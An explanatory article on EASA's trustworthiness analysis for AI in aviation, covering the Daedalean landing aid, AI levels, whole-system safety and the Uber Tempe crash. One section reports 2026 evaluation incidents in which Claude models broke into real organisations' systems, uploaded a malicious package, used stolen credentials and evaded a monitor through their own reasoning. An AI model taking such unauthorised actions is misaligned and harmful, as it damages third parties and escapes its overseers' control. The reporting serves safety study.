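# Trustworthiness analysis of AI-based systems: assessing safety, security and ethics for the system as a whole

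## What an AI-based system is and what a trustworthiness analysis examines

A trustworthiness analysis is a structured examination of a system that contains artificial intelligence. The organisation that wants approval for the system first describes who will use it, for what tasks and in what conditions. It then looks for ways the system could cause an accident, ways an attacker could interfere with it, and ethical problems such as unfair treatment or a loss of human control. The analysis begins during design and continues after the system enters service.

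Several industries have similar procedures. The fullest published one comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. EASA set it out in a concept paper, a document published before any binding rule exists to tell companies what evidence the agency expects to ask for. The latest final text is Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024).

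### A camera, a neural network and a runway

One of the worked cases in Issue 02 is Daedalean's Visual Landing System, a landing aid for small aircraft. EASA's description draws on a 2020 study by the agency and the company and on a 2022 report from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The system serves general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying) and works only by day, in weather clear enough to fly by eye, and on runways with a hard surface. It uses a high-resolution, forward-looking camera on the aircraft's nose to recognise and track the runways in view, and the pilot selects one unless a flight plan has already done so. During the final descent, the cockpit display shows how far the aircraft has drifted sideways from the approach path and how far it is above or below it. A radio-based instrument landing system gives pilots the same kind of guidance but needs transmitters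 at the airport.

Conventional software first prepares each camera image. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, then finds the runway, and conventional software crops the image around it. Neural-network processing recovers the runway's geometry from this crop, in effect the positions of its four corners. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the runway, filters successive estimates so that errors do not build up from frame to frame, and converts the result into the two deviations displayed to the pilot. Each output comes with an uncertainty estimate and a validity flag. The system switches its guidance off if an image looks unlike the training data or the uncertainty is high.

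EASA breaks all this down into 22 small functions. Neural networks perform two of them, the camera unit performs three and the display performs two. The main processing unit performs the other fifteen, including tracking, filtering, health monitoring and deciding whether to enable or disable the output.

A model is a function with adjustable parameters that turns inputs into outputs, and training sets the parameters. In the example, the model is the trained network. An AI constituent is a bounded group of hardware and software that contains one or more models and the processing immediately before and after them, such as the network with its image preparation and filtering. (EASA's 2024 text uses the term "AI/ML constituent", where ML means machine learning.) An AI-based subsystem contains at least one AI constituent. The AI-based system is the whole that performs a function for its users,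 which in the example consists of the camera, image processing and cockpit display.

What counts as part of the system depends on the branch of aviation. For equipment on board an aircraft, EASA uses an engineering definition of a system as a combination of related items arranged to perform a function, so a pilot who looks at the runway display is outside the system. For air traffic management, EU law defines a functional system that also includes procedures and people, so an air traffic controller who works with an AI tool is part of it.

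EASA presents the runway case as a trial of its guidance, and it does not amount to a certification. The flight tests used uncertified off-the-shelf processors, and neither of the two underlying reports set out complete requirements for the system. The trial covers safety and security but includes no ethics-based assessment, which EASA wants for every application.

### Trustworthiness and trust

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) treats trustworthiness as something assessors can estimate from evidence or observation, whereas trust includes a person's subjective opinion and willingness to be vulnerable to the thing trusted. A pilot who lands a few times with good guidance on the runway display may come to trust it, and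 that trust can be too great or too small for what the system can do. EASA uses the term over-reliance for a user's excessive dependence on a system. The runway display offers some protection against this because it includes an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners where the network has placed them, so the pilot can see whether they are in the right place.

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A working group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the bodies' joint committee for information technology, collected contributions and based the wording on what they had in common. The phrase "in a verifiable way" matters most for an analysis. Under this definition, a landing aid that would never mislead anyone is still not trustworthy if nobody can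 produce evidence of that.

The definition does not specify whose expectations count, or which ones. The EU has described trustworthy AI more concretely. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) recounts that the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 and that the group issued ethics guidelines in 2019. Under these guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, respects ethical principles and values, and is robust. Robustness is both technical and social, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm. The group also drew up seven more specific requirements, and EASA bases the questions in its ethics-based assessment on them.

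So a trustworthiness analysis cannot consist of a survey of whether pilots like the product. It has to produce evidence about the system that someone else can check. (How well the word "trustworthiness" holds together as a single quality is a matter of dispute.)

### How a model comes by its behaviour

Developers trained the runway network with supervised learning. People marked the four runway corners in each training image, and the learning algorithm adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the difference between its outputs and these labels. In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels, and the algorithm looks for structure in them, for instance by grouping similar items into clusters. In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called an agent, takes actions in an environment, receives positive or negative rewards depending on the effects of those actions, and adjusts by trial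 and error. These categories can overlap, and developers often combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, which is called semi-supervised learning.

Symbolic AI, which EASA calls logic- and knowledge-based AI, draws inferences from an explicit store of facts and rules, as the expert systems of earlier decades did. It does not need to learn from examples. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards have led some applicants to return to this approach. Hybrid AI combines techniques. For example, a system might use a neural network to interpret a scene and a reasoning engine to draw conclusions from it. EASA says in Issue 02 that it will also consider large language models, the technology behind chatbots, under the hybrid heading.

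AI-based systems also differ in when they learn. With offline learning, the developer freezes the model at the end of development, so every aircraft flies with the same parameters that the authority examined. With online learning, the parameters keep changing during operation.

EASA's Roadmap also lists statistical approaches to AI, such as Bayesian estimation, which updates a probability as new data arrive. This makes the boundary of "AI" somewhat unclear, because many filters that smooth position estimates use Bayesian estimation, yet EASA counts the filter in the runway system as traditional software. The agency has said it will define a precise boundary for each approach and does not intend to include rule-based algorithms that authorities have already certified. The label matters little for the runway system, because the filter is part of the AI-based system either way.

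### Hazard, severity and risk

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. An obvious hazard for the landing aid is guidance that looks valid but points to one side of the runway. Complete loss of guidance is also a hazard, but usually a less serious one, because the pilot notices it and can fly by eye.

Severity is how bad the effect would be. EASA's rules for aircraft sort failure conditions into four classes: Minor, Major, Hazardous and Catastrophic. The name "Hazardous" can be confusing, because it refers to one degree of severity, whereas a hazard can have any degree. Risk combines severity with likelihood, and the basic rule of aviation safety is that the worse a failure's effect, the rarer the failure has to be.

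EASA assumes failure conditions up to Hazardous for the runway system, as long as the guidance only appears on a display. If someone connected the system to the autopilot, EASA would want to consider more severe ones.

Residual risk is the risk left after all protective measures. In its AI guidance, EASA also uses the term more narrowly, for the risk that remains because an applicant could not fully meet some of the objectives. These are likely to be objectives for learning assurance or explainability. Learning assurance consists of planned activities that give confidence that a trained model meets its requirements and works on data it has not seen. Explainability is the capability to give people understandable and relevant information on how the system reached its result. An applicant who falls short on either should first reduce the gap by design and then add a protective layer around the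 AI.

In the runway case, EASA considers that the applicant can fully cover all the objectives, so it lists no extra layer. Because the requirements are incomplete and the hardware is uncertified, full coverage looks more like an assumption of the exercise than a finding from it.

### Four building blocks, one of them always in full

The trustworthiness analysis is the first of four building blocks in EASA's framework and serves as a gate to the other three.

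AI assurance covers how developers built the AI part. It includes learning assurance, the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need, and the recording of operational data. Human factors for AI covers what the system should explain to the people operating it and when, how they share work with it, and what happens when either side makes an error. AI safety risk mitigation protects against residual risk. It assumes that a complex model may remain too much of a "black box" for every objective to be met.

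EASA adjusts the depth of work in these three blocks to the application. An AI that can contribute to a severe failure, or that takes over much of the human's role, has to meet more objectives than a minor aid does. But EASA requires the full trustworthiness analysis for any application. This makes sense because the analysis determines how much work the other blocks need. For example, an applicant cannot know how much assurance the runway network needs before working out what a wrong answer could do to the aircraft. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's 2026 draft, reports that the draft uses the same arrangement but renames the human factors block "human-centred design".

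The analysis starts with a description of the system, which EASA calls characterisation. The applicant lists the end users, their roles and expected expertise, and the high-level tasks that each of them performs with the system. A high-level task is something like landing on the chosen runway, rather than a step like cropping an image. The applicant then determines what the system is and writes a concept of operations, which explains from the users' point of view who does what in which scenarios. These must include scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected.

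The concept of operations includes the operational domain, the conditions in which the complete system should work. For the landing aid, these include altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation, time of day and weather. The AI constituent has a more detailed version, the operational design domain, which adds the brightness and contrast of the camera image. Developers need this detail to collect the right training data, because a network trained only on high-contrast images may fail on a washed-out one.

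The applicant next carries out a functional analysis, which divides the system's job into functions and allocates each to a part, as in the list of 22 above. It also has to show how end users' views informed the design. The safety, security and ethics-based assessments can start once the description is complete. Aviation companies already have to carry out safety and security assessments. EASA keeps the principles of both and adds guidance specific to AI. The ethics-based assessment is newer. All three assessments continue through the approval process, and the safety assessment carries on with data from actual operations.

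### AI levels

The description also classifies the system by AI level, which expresses how much decision-making and action passes from the human to the system. EASA based the scale on a 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues, who split work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and observed that designers can automate each part to a different degree. EASA added authority, the ability to make decisions without another party's approval. Issue 02 has six levels, from 1A to 3B. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists a Level 0 below them.

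| AI level | What the system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation (added in 2026) | Acquires and analyses information automatically, with no link to decision-making | No direct interaction with the system |
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps the end user acquire or analyse information | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Helps the end user choose between courses of action | Full |
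| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically; the end user directs its decisions | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically; the end user can override it when safety or security requires | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable |

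An example of Level 1B is a program that listens to air traffic control and suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept. Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, which steers an airliner between gate and runway while the crew monitors it, is at Level 2A. For Level 2B, EASA imagines a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and can swap tasks in real time. At Level 3A, one operator might monitor a fleet of drones and end the flight of any that raises an alert.

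A system's level stays fixed. It reflects the most that the system can do with its users, even if it does less in some phases of flight. Applicants should classify the system by its high-level tasks. If they divide those tasks into small enough steps, there is always one that no human supervises, and classifying by that step would give a level that is too high. In case of doubt, the higher level applies.

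EASA classifies the runway system as Level 1A because it gives the pilot information and suggests no action. This classification is debatable because EASA's own list of functions includes a signal that a landing manoeuvre should be aborted. Advice to abort looks much like decision support, which would make the system Level 1B. The signal seems to count towards the level even if conventional monitoring software produces it. Only tasks of subsystems without machine learning are excluded, and EASA assigns the signal to the main processing unit, which is part of the AI-based subsystem. Connecting the guidance to an autopilot would raise the level further, probably to Level 2 or beyond.

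### Issue 02 and Proposed Issue 03

Two versions of EASA's guidance matter at the end of 2026. EASA published Issue 02 on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. It treats supervised learning in depth, includes a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, and allows only models that the developer has frozen before approval. EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive, and can apply them to individual certification projects until formal rules arrive.

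The agency published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) said the new text adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026. In early December, EASA's consultation page still listed only the proposed version, so Issue 02 remains the latest final text and Issue 03 shows what the agency intends. EASA is developing binding rules separately. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the first proposal for these rules was awaiting the agency's responses to public comments.

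## Why the complete system is assessed and not the model alone

EASA begins its guidance on describing an AI-based system by instructing the applicant to consider the system as a whole, and not its subsystems or AI constituents. The agency offers little argument for this. The case for doing so comes from safety engineering and from a more recent dispute about AI models, and some parts of the case are easier to defend than others.

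### One model in different systems

If a neural network on an office computer puts the corners of a runway in the wrong place, the mistake harms no one. In the landing aid, the same mistake shifts the guidance on the cockpit display, and the pilot may not notice. If someone connected the guidance to the autopilot, the mistake would move the aircraft. The network and its accuracy are the same in each case, but its output is used differently, so nobody can tell how dangerous an error is by examining the network alone.

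*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an undated blog post, illustrates the idea with an extreme example, a program whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". The program can only label pictures of food, however capable its model is.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay that a question about AI safety has no clear meaning until someone specifies the context. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) discusses the essay. Their main concern was misuse. A request for a persuasive email to a bank's customers could come from the bank or from someone who wants to rob them, and the model can't be relied on to distinguish the two because a fraudster will leave that detail out. Narayanan and Kapoor compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They concluded that work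 on the model alone is unlikely to achieve much.

The parts of a system still need their own tests, even though their safety depends on how they are used. A tyre test, for example, is useful only because its designers know roughly what a tyre must withstand on a car. Similarly, the accuracy that the runway network needs depends on how close to the ground the pilot relies on it. A part can be tested alone, but the result it must achieve to pass depends on the whole system. This approach works well for parts with a known job, but less well for a general-purpose model, which thousands of companies may put to uses that its developer never considered.

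### Parts that work and a whole that doesn't

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is an emergent property of a system, meaning that it appears only when the system's parts operate together. On this view, an accident can happen even when no part is broken. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, extend the idea to trust and ethics, and treat all three as properties of the human-AI team. They suspect that it may be practically impossible to design a safe AI, but consider it feasible to design for safe use.

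A hypothetical fault in the landing aid shows how this could happen. Suppose the tracking software drops a runway after it stops detecting it for a second, then picks up the nearest one it can find, and the display shows guidance to whichever runway the tracker supplies. Both rules are sensible, and both programs could pass every test against their specifications. But at an airport with two parallel runways, a moment of glare could make the tracker switch to the wrong runway, and the display would then give the pilot steady, accurate guidance to it.

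A good analysis of the whole system can lead to better requirements for its parts, but someone still has to do that analysis first. A critic could answer that the specification was at fault, since testing the tracker would have been enough if its requirements had mentioned parallel runways. This is true, but someone would have had to think about airports, glare and pilots to write that requirement, and the tracker's code contains none of these.

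Whole-system assessment also faces a practical objection, because nobody can verify a complicated system in one piece. Engineers divide such systems into parts so that the questions they must answer are manageable. I know of no aviation authority that disputes this, and whole-system assessment would be useless if it did not allow such division.

 

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe how engineers can divide a system into parts while still considering it as a whole. They treat safety as a property of architecture, the way parts are organised and connected, and ask how to combine trusted parts with parts that are not fully trusted. If an AI part performs a function alone, it must meet every safety requirement on that function, and they doubt this is acceptable unless the requirements are very light. A designer can instead add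 a monitor, a simpler program that checks the AI's output and blocks it or marks it invalid. The monitor then needs the most rigorous development, and the AI can be developed less rigorously. If losing the function is the greater concern, the designer can add a backup, but the system then needs a way to detect that the AI has gone wrong.

Engineers can verify each of these parts separately, but they can only determine how much to require of each by analyzing the whole system. A monitor that checks whether the output lies within a normal range will accept an answer that is plausible but wrong, such as guidance to one side of the runway. Catching this error would require a monitor with more information about the situation, and Fenn and colleagues warn that the added complexity can make the monitor itself harder to verify.

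Adding a simple monitor to a part that nobody can verify has worked well in at least one case. Hobbs and Li describe a system on F-16 fighters that watches the aircraft's path and briefly takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. They credit the system, which entered service in 2014, with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. It contains no machine learning. The part that nobody can verify is the pilot, and the monitor makes the combination safer without changing the pilot.

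### People as causes

An engineer might still prefer to leave people out of the system, because nobody can specify or test a pilot the way they test a circuit. There is also a risk that a company will count its users as part of the system so it can blame them for its product's faults.

People's behaviour depends on the machine they supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Making the software more reliable can therefore make its supervisor less likely to notice when it does fail. An assessment of the software alone would miss this effect.

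The NTSB report shows that including people in the assessment can shift some of the blame from the operator to the company. Once the investigators treated the operator's inattention as something the company should have expected, they could ask what the company had done about it.

### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a Volvo, and one employee was supervising from behind the wheel.

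The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did next from its records. Lidar, which appears in the table, measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | None |
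| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
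| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

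The braking rules made matters worse. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software waited one second after recognising an emergency. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software didn't signal that the wait had begun. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking could have reduced the force of the impact.

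The Volvo had its own emergency braking from the factory. Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which makes the result look better than it would be with real ones. But in a track test by a British research centre, a standard car of the same model also either missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

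The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months earlier. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, although it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

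The failure is hard to attribute to a single part. The software reported no sensor faults. The classification was clearly wrong, but the path prediction and the braking worked as their designers intended, and the factory brakes were off on purpose. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

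Several changes could have prevented the death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The factory brakes would probably have helped. Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

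Uber's simulation gives some support to improving individual parts instead, because better software would have been enough to prevent the accident. However, Uber's operators already trained for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, while its software designers had made no provision for them. Comparing the operator training with the software design would have exposed this gap. The accident shows that decisions made for reasonable technical reasons can remove one protection after another until only a distracted person is left, although one case examined with hindsight can't prove that a whole-system analysis would have found the gap in time.

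### Dangers that travel with the model

The most serious challenge to the whole-system view is that some properties of a model carry over into every system that uses it. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software has that ability wherever someone installs it. The same is true of dispositions, such as a tendency to ignore limits when a task is difficult.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two traditions. Conventional safety engineering works "downstream", on a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Research on the most advanced models works "upstream", on questions that don't depend on a particular application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. EASA's analysis is downstream.

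Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Cullen agreed with much of their essay but argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is about what makes a safety question meaningful, while Cullen's is about where to intervene. Someone can consistently believe that safety is a property of the whole system and that the best way to improve a particular system is to retrain its model.

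A series of incidents in 2026 challenged both positions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reported a fourth incident and gave a different explanation.

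In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but not which machines it was allowed to attack. The outside company that built the tests had misconfigured them, so the models could reach the internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

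In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September. It now considers the configuration error the immediate cause, and says the error also exposed a failure in the models, which explained away evidence that the targets were real and pursued the task recklessly.

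Part of the evidence for the second failure comes from running different models on the same test. In a simulated copy of the faulty test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also reran parts of the original incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 carried on despite clearer signs that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model therefore made a large difference, but the simulation figures need some caution because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

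Changes to the system would also have made a large difference. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The filters on its public products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but testers routinely switch those filters off for this kind of evaluation.

The two kinds of protection can interfere with each other. Anthropic tested another monitor, which reads records of a model's work afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. Testing the monitor or the model alone could easily have missed this interference.

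Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions without the configuration error, in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

This makes it hard to claim that safety is never a property of the model. A developer who knew that Mythos 5 behaved this way would have reason to worry about any system that gave it similar tools. (EU law accordingly places some duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models.) But how much to worry still depends on the tools. The same model could do very little harm if its only outputs were "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", and not much more if it could only move two indicators on a display. The more a system lets its model do, the more an assessor needs to know about the model.

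### Describing the whole system

The Anthropic tests also show what happens when the description of a system is wrong. The description put the system's boundary at the edge of a closed network, but the system actually extended beyond it. EASA sets seven objectives for describing a system correctly before any assessment begins. The right-hand column below applies them to the landing aid. The list of functions and the AI level come from EASA, and the other entries are illustrations based on EASA's description of the product.

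| Objective | What the applicant does | Application to the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| CO-01 | Lists the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise | The pilot, who can fly by eye and remains responsible for the landing |
| CO-02 | Identifies each user's goals and high-level tasks | Landing on the chosen runway |
| CO-03 | Determines what the system is, using the definition for that branch of aviation | Camera, image processing and display |
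| CO-04 | Writes the concept of operations, including the operational domain | Daytime approaches to hard runways in clear weather, including approaches on which the guidance switches off |
| CO-05 | Documents how end users' input influenced development | Pilots' comments on, for example, the enlarged picture of the runway |
| CO-06 | Breaks the system down into functions and allocates each to a part | 22 functions, of which neural networks perform two |
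| CL-01 | Classifies the system by AI level and justifies the choice | Level 1A |

The applicant starts with people and tasks, and reaches the neural networks only at CO-06, when it divides the functions between AI and conventional parts. EASA thus answers the objection that engineers must break systems down, because they still do so after they have said what the whole system is for. The breakdown then helps them identify hazards and set requirements for the AI constituent.

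In CO-01, the applicant must also state what it assumes about users' training and skills, and whether they will work with the system as a team. These assumptions deserve scrutiny because writing that the pilot will keep looking outside does not ensure that the pilot will do so, just as Uber's procedures requiring operators to watch the road did not ensure that they would.

CO-04 requires the most work. The applicant describes each scenario from the user's point of view, as a sequence of actions triggered by an event, and states which tasks belong to the human and which to the system. The description must also show how operating conditions are related. For the landing aid, the acceptable sideways deviation might be wide far from the runway and narrow close to it, so separate ranges for distance and deviation would describe the conditions badly.

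EASA's note on scenarios in which the AI underperforms does not mention scenarios in which the user underperforms, although EASA covers human error in its separate guidance on human factors. Given the Tempe crash, it would be sensible for an applicant to include both kinds of scenario in the concept of operations from the start.

Under CO-05, EASA expects end-user representatives to take part in planning, design, testing and certification, which demands more than a round of interviews. It also expects a record of their involvement.

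Real projects may not follow this sequence. Fenn and colleagues point out that system architects often don't work from the top down, although people commonly assume they do. A company may well start with a promising neural network and then look for a use for it. It can still complete all seven objectives, but it risks describing the users and tasks to suit the network it already has.

### Where the system ends

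The definition of "system" used to answer CO-03 changes what the assessment covers. Under the airborne definition, the landing aid system excludes the pilot, the pilot's training and the flying club's rules about when to use the device. If an airport used a similar camera to help controllers watch aircraft on approach, the system under the air traffic definition would include the controllers, the number of them on duty and the procedure they follow when the picture disappears.

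The airborne definition accounts for people through CO-01, CO-02 and the concept of operations, and through the separate work on human factors. But they enter as assumptions about how someone will use the system, whereas in air traffic management they are part of the system. Air traffic organisations therefore have to manage a change of staff or procedure as a change to the functional system, and the authority approves the complete change, including the people and procedures.

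Uber's switch from two operators to one shows why the definition could matter. Under a definition like the airborne one, the system did not change, because the sensors, software and brakes stayed the same. An assessor would have noticed the switch only by going back to the assumptions. If the definition had included people, as the air traffic one does, Uber would have removed part of the system. The NTSB came close to this second view when it described the second operator as a layer of safety that Uber had removed.

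The widest boundary isn't necessarily the best. The NTSB's list of contributing factors includes the state of Arizona, but no applicant could include a state government in its product, and a manufacturer can't control how every flying club behaves. "The whole system" is therefore partly a convention that depends on what the applicant can control and what the law requires. The best safeguard is probably to record what lies outside the boundary as explicit assumptions and check in service whether they still hold.

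### Why small functions mislead

For CL-01, EASA warns applicants against splitting the system into small functions. The landing aid's software, for example, chooses where to crop each camera image and then crops it, and no pilot approves this or could intervene in time. Read literally, the AI level table would put that step at Level 3B. Almost any computer program contains such steps, so nearly every system would end up in the top class, and the level would not reflect how much of the human's job the system had taken over.

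Classifying the system at too high a level would also add objectives to meet. If a display that helps a pilot line up with a runway were classified as Level 3, it would fall outside EASA's guidance, because Issue 02 doesn't cover that level. Classifying by the high-level task avoids both problems. EASA adds that automatic actions can occur in a Level 1 system without affecting its level, which seems to cover the landing aid's ability to switch its own guidance off.

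Applicants could also make the opposite mistake, describing the high-level task so broadly that the AI appears only to assist. They have more reason to do this, because it could let them avoid some objectives. EASA limits this by requiring a justification and by using the highest level that any of the system's tasks reaches. But someone still has to decide what is a separate task and what is only a step within one. The landing aid's level is uncertain because its signal to abort a landing could be either.

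## Whether the same analysis fits every kind of learning

None of the seven objectives for describing a system requires stating how its model learned. In Issue 02, EASA assumes for the trustworthiness analysis that "there is no distinction depending on the type of learning selected". It concludes that the objectives apply equally to supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. This claim covers the description of the system and the safety, security and ethics-based assessments, but not AI assurance, which is the separate work on data and training.

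EASA gives no argument for the assumption, but one is easy to supply. A careful engineer could list the landing aid's users, the harm that wrong guidance would do, an attacker's possible motives and the people who live under the approach path before anyone had decided how to find a runway in a camera image. Changing the training method later would not change the list.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025), from the University of York, divides the analysis at the same point. It adapts AMLAS, a six-stage method for arguing that a supervised-learning component is safe, to reinforcement learning. The first stage is unchanged. It starts from a description of the system and its surroundings and produces safety requirements for the component, and these requirements must not depend on the technology inside it. The later stages needed changes,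 especially the one that deals with data.

### Collision avoidance built three ways

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test because engineers can build it in very different ways. Airliners carry TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close but often raises false alarms. ACAS X is its intended successor. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with two simplified open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

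In the turning system, the state *s* consists of the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, both speeds, the time until the two are closest, and the previous advice. The system can report no conflict, or advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each possible piece of advice *a* has a score Q(*s*, *a*) for how desirable it would be in that state, and the system issues the one with the highest score:

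advice(*s*) = argmaxₐ Q(*s*, *a*)

There are several ways to produce the scores. In the original design, engineers write a probabilistic model of how the aircraft may move after each piece of advice, and a computer uses it to calculate every score in advance. The result is a lookup table built without any training. The raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced table for horizontal advice takes up more than two gigabytes, but a current flight management computer has only about half a gigabyte of memory.

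A neural network can compress the table. Developers train it to reproduce the entries, so the learning is supervised, with each entry as a labelled example. Developers could instead skip the table and use reinforcement learning. An agent would fly a very large number of simulated encounters, penalised heavily for a near-collision and lightly for a needless turn, and would estimate the scores from the results.

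The parts of the analysis that cover users, tasks and harm would be nearly identical for all three versions. A pilot could not tell from the cockpit which one was on board. In each, the worst error is advice to turn towards the other aircraft, but missing advice is also dangerous, and needless advice adds to the pilot's workload. An attacker who wants to disrupt air traffic has the same motives whichever version is installed.

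The analysis may suit every kind of learning equally, but the decision to carry it out still depends on the technique. EASA's AI guidance applies only to systems that contain a machine-learning model, so the maker of the lookup-table version would not have to do an ethics-based assessment, although the people on board face the same dangers. Some of the ethical questions, such as whether pilots rely on the advice too much, also apply to a table.

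### What the evidence has to show

The description of the system also affects the evidence about its model. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) treat the concept of operations and the operational domain as central to learning assurance.

From there the work diverges. The table below gives illustrative errors, all but the last from collision avoidance.

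| Technique | Source of the behaviour | What an assessor has to check | An error that could slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Calculation from a model of aircraft motion | Whether the model matches real flight | Pilots react more slowly than the model assumes |
| Supervised learning | Labelled examples | Coverage of the operating conditions; correct labels | The data lack a rare kind of encounter |
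| Unsupervised learning | Unlabelled examples | Whether the patterns found mean anything for safety | A stable grouping puts a dangerous encounter among harmless ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for actions, usually in a simulator | The reward, the simulator's fidelity and the range of situations explored | A manoeuvre earns rewards in simulation and fails in real air |
| Knowledge-based AI | Stored facts and rules | Whether the rules are correct, complete and consistent | Two sound rules conflict when a third aircraft appears |
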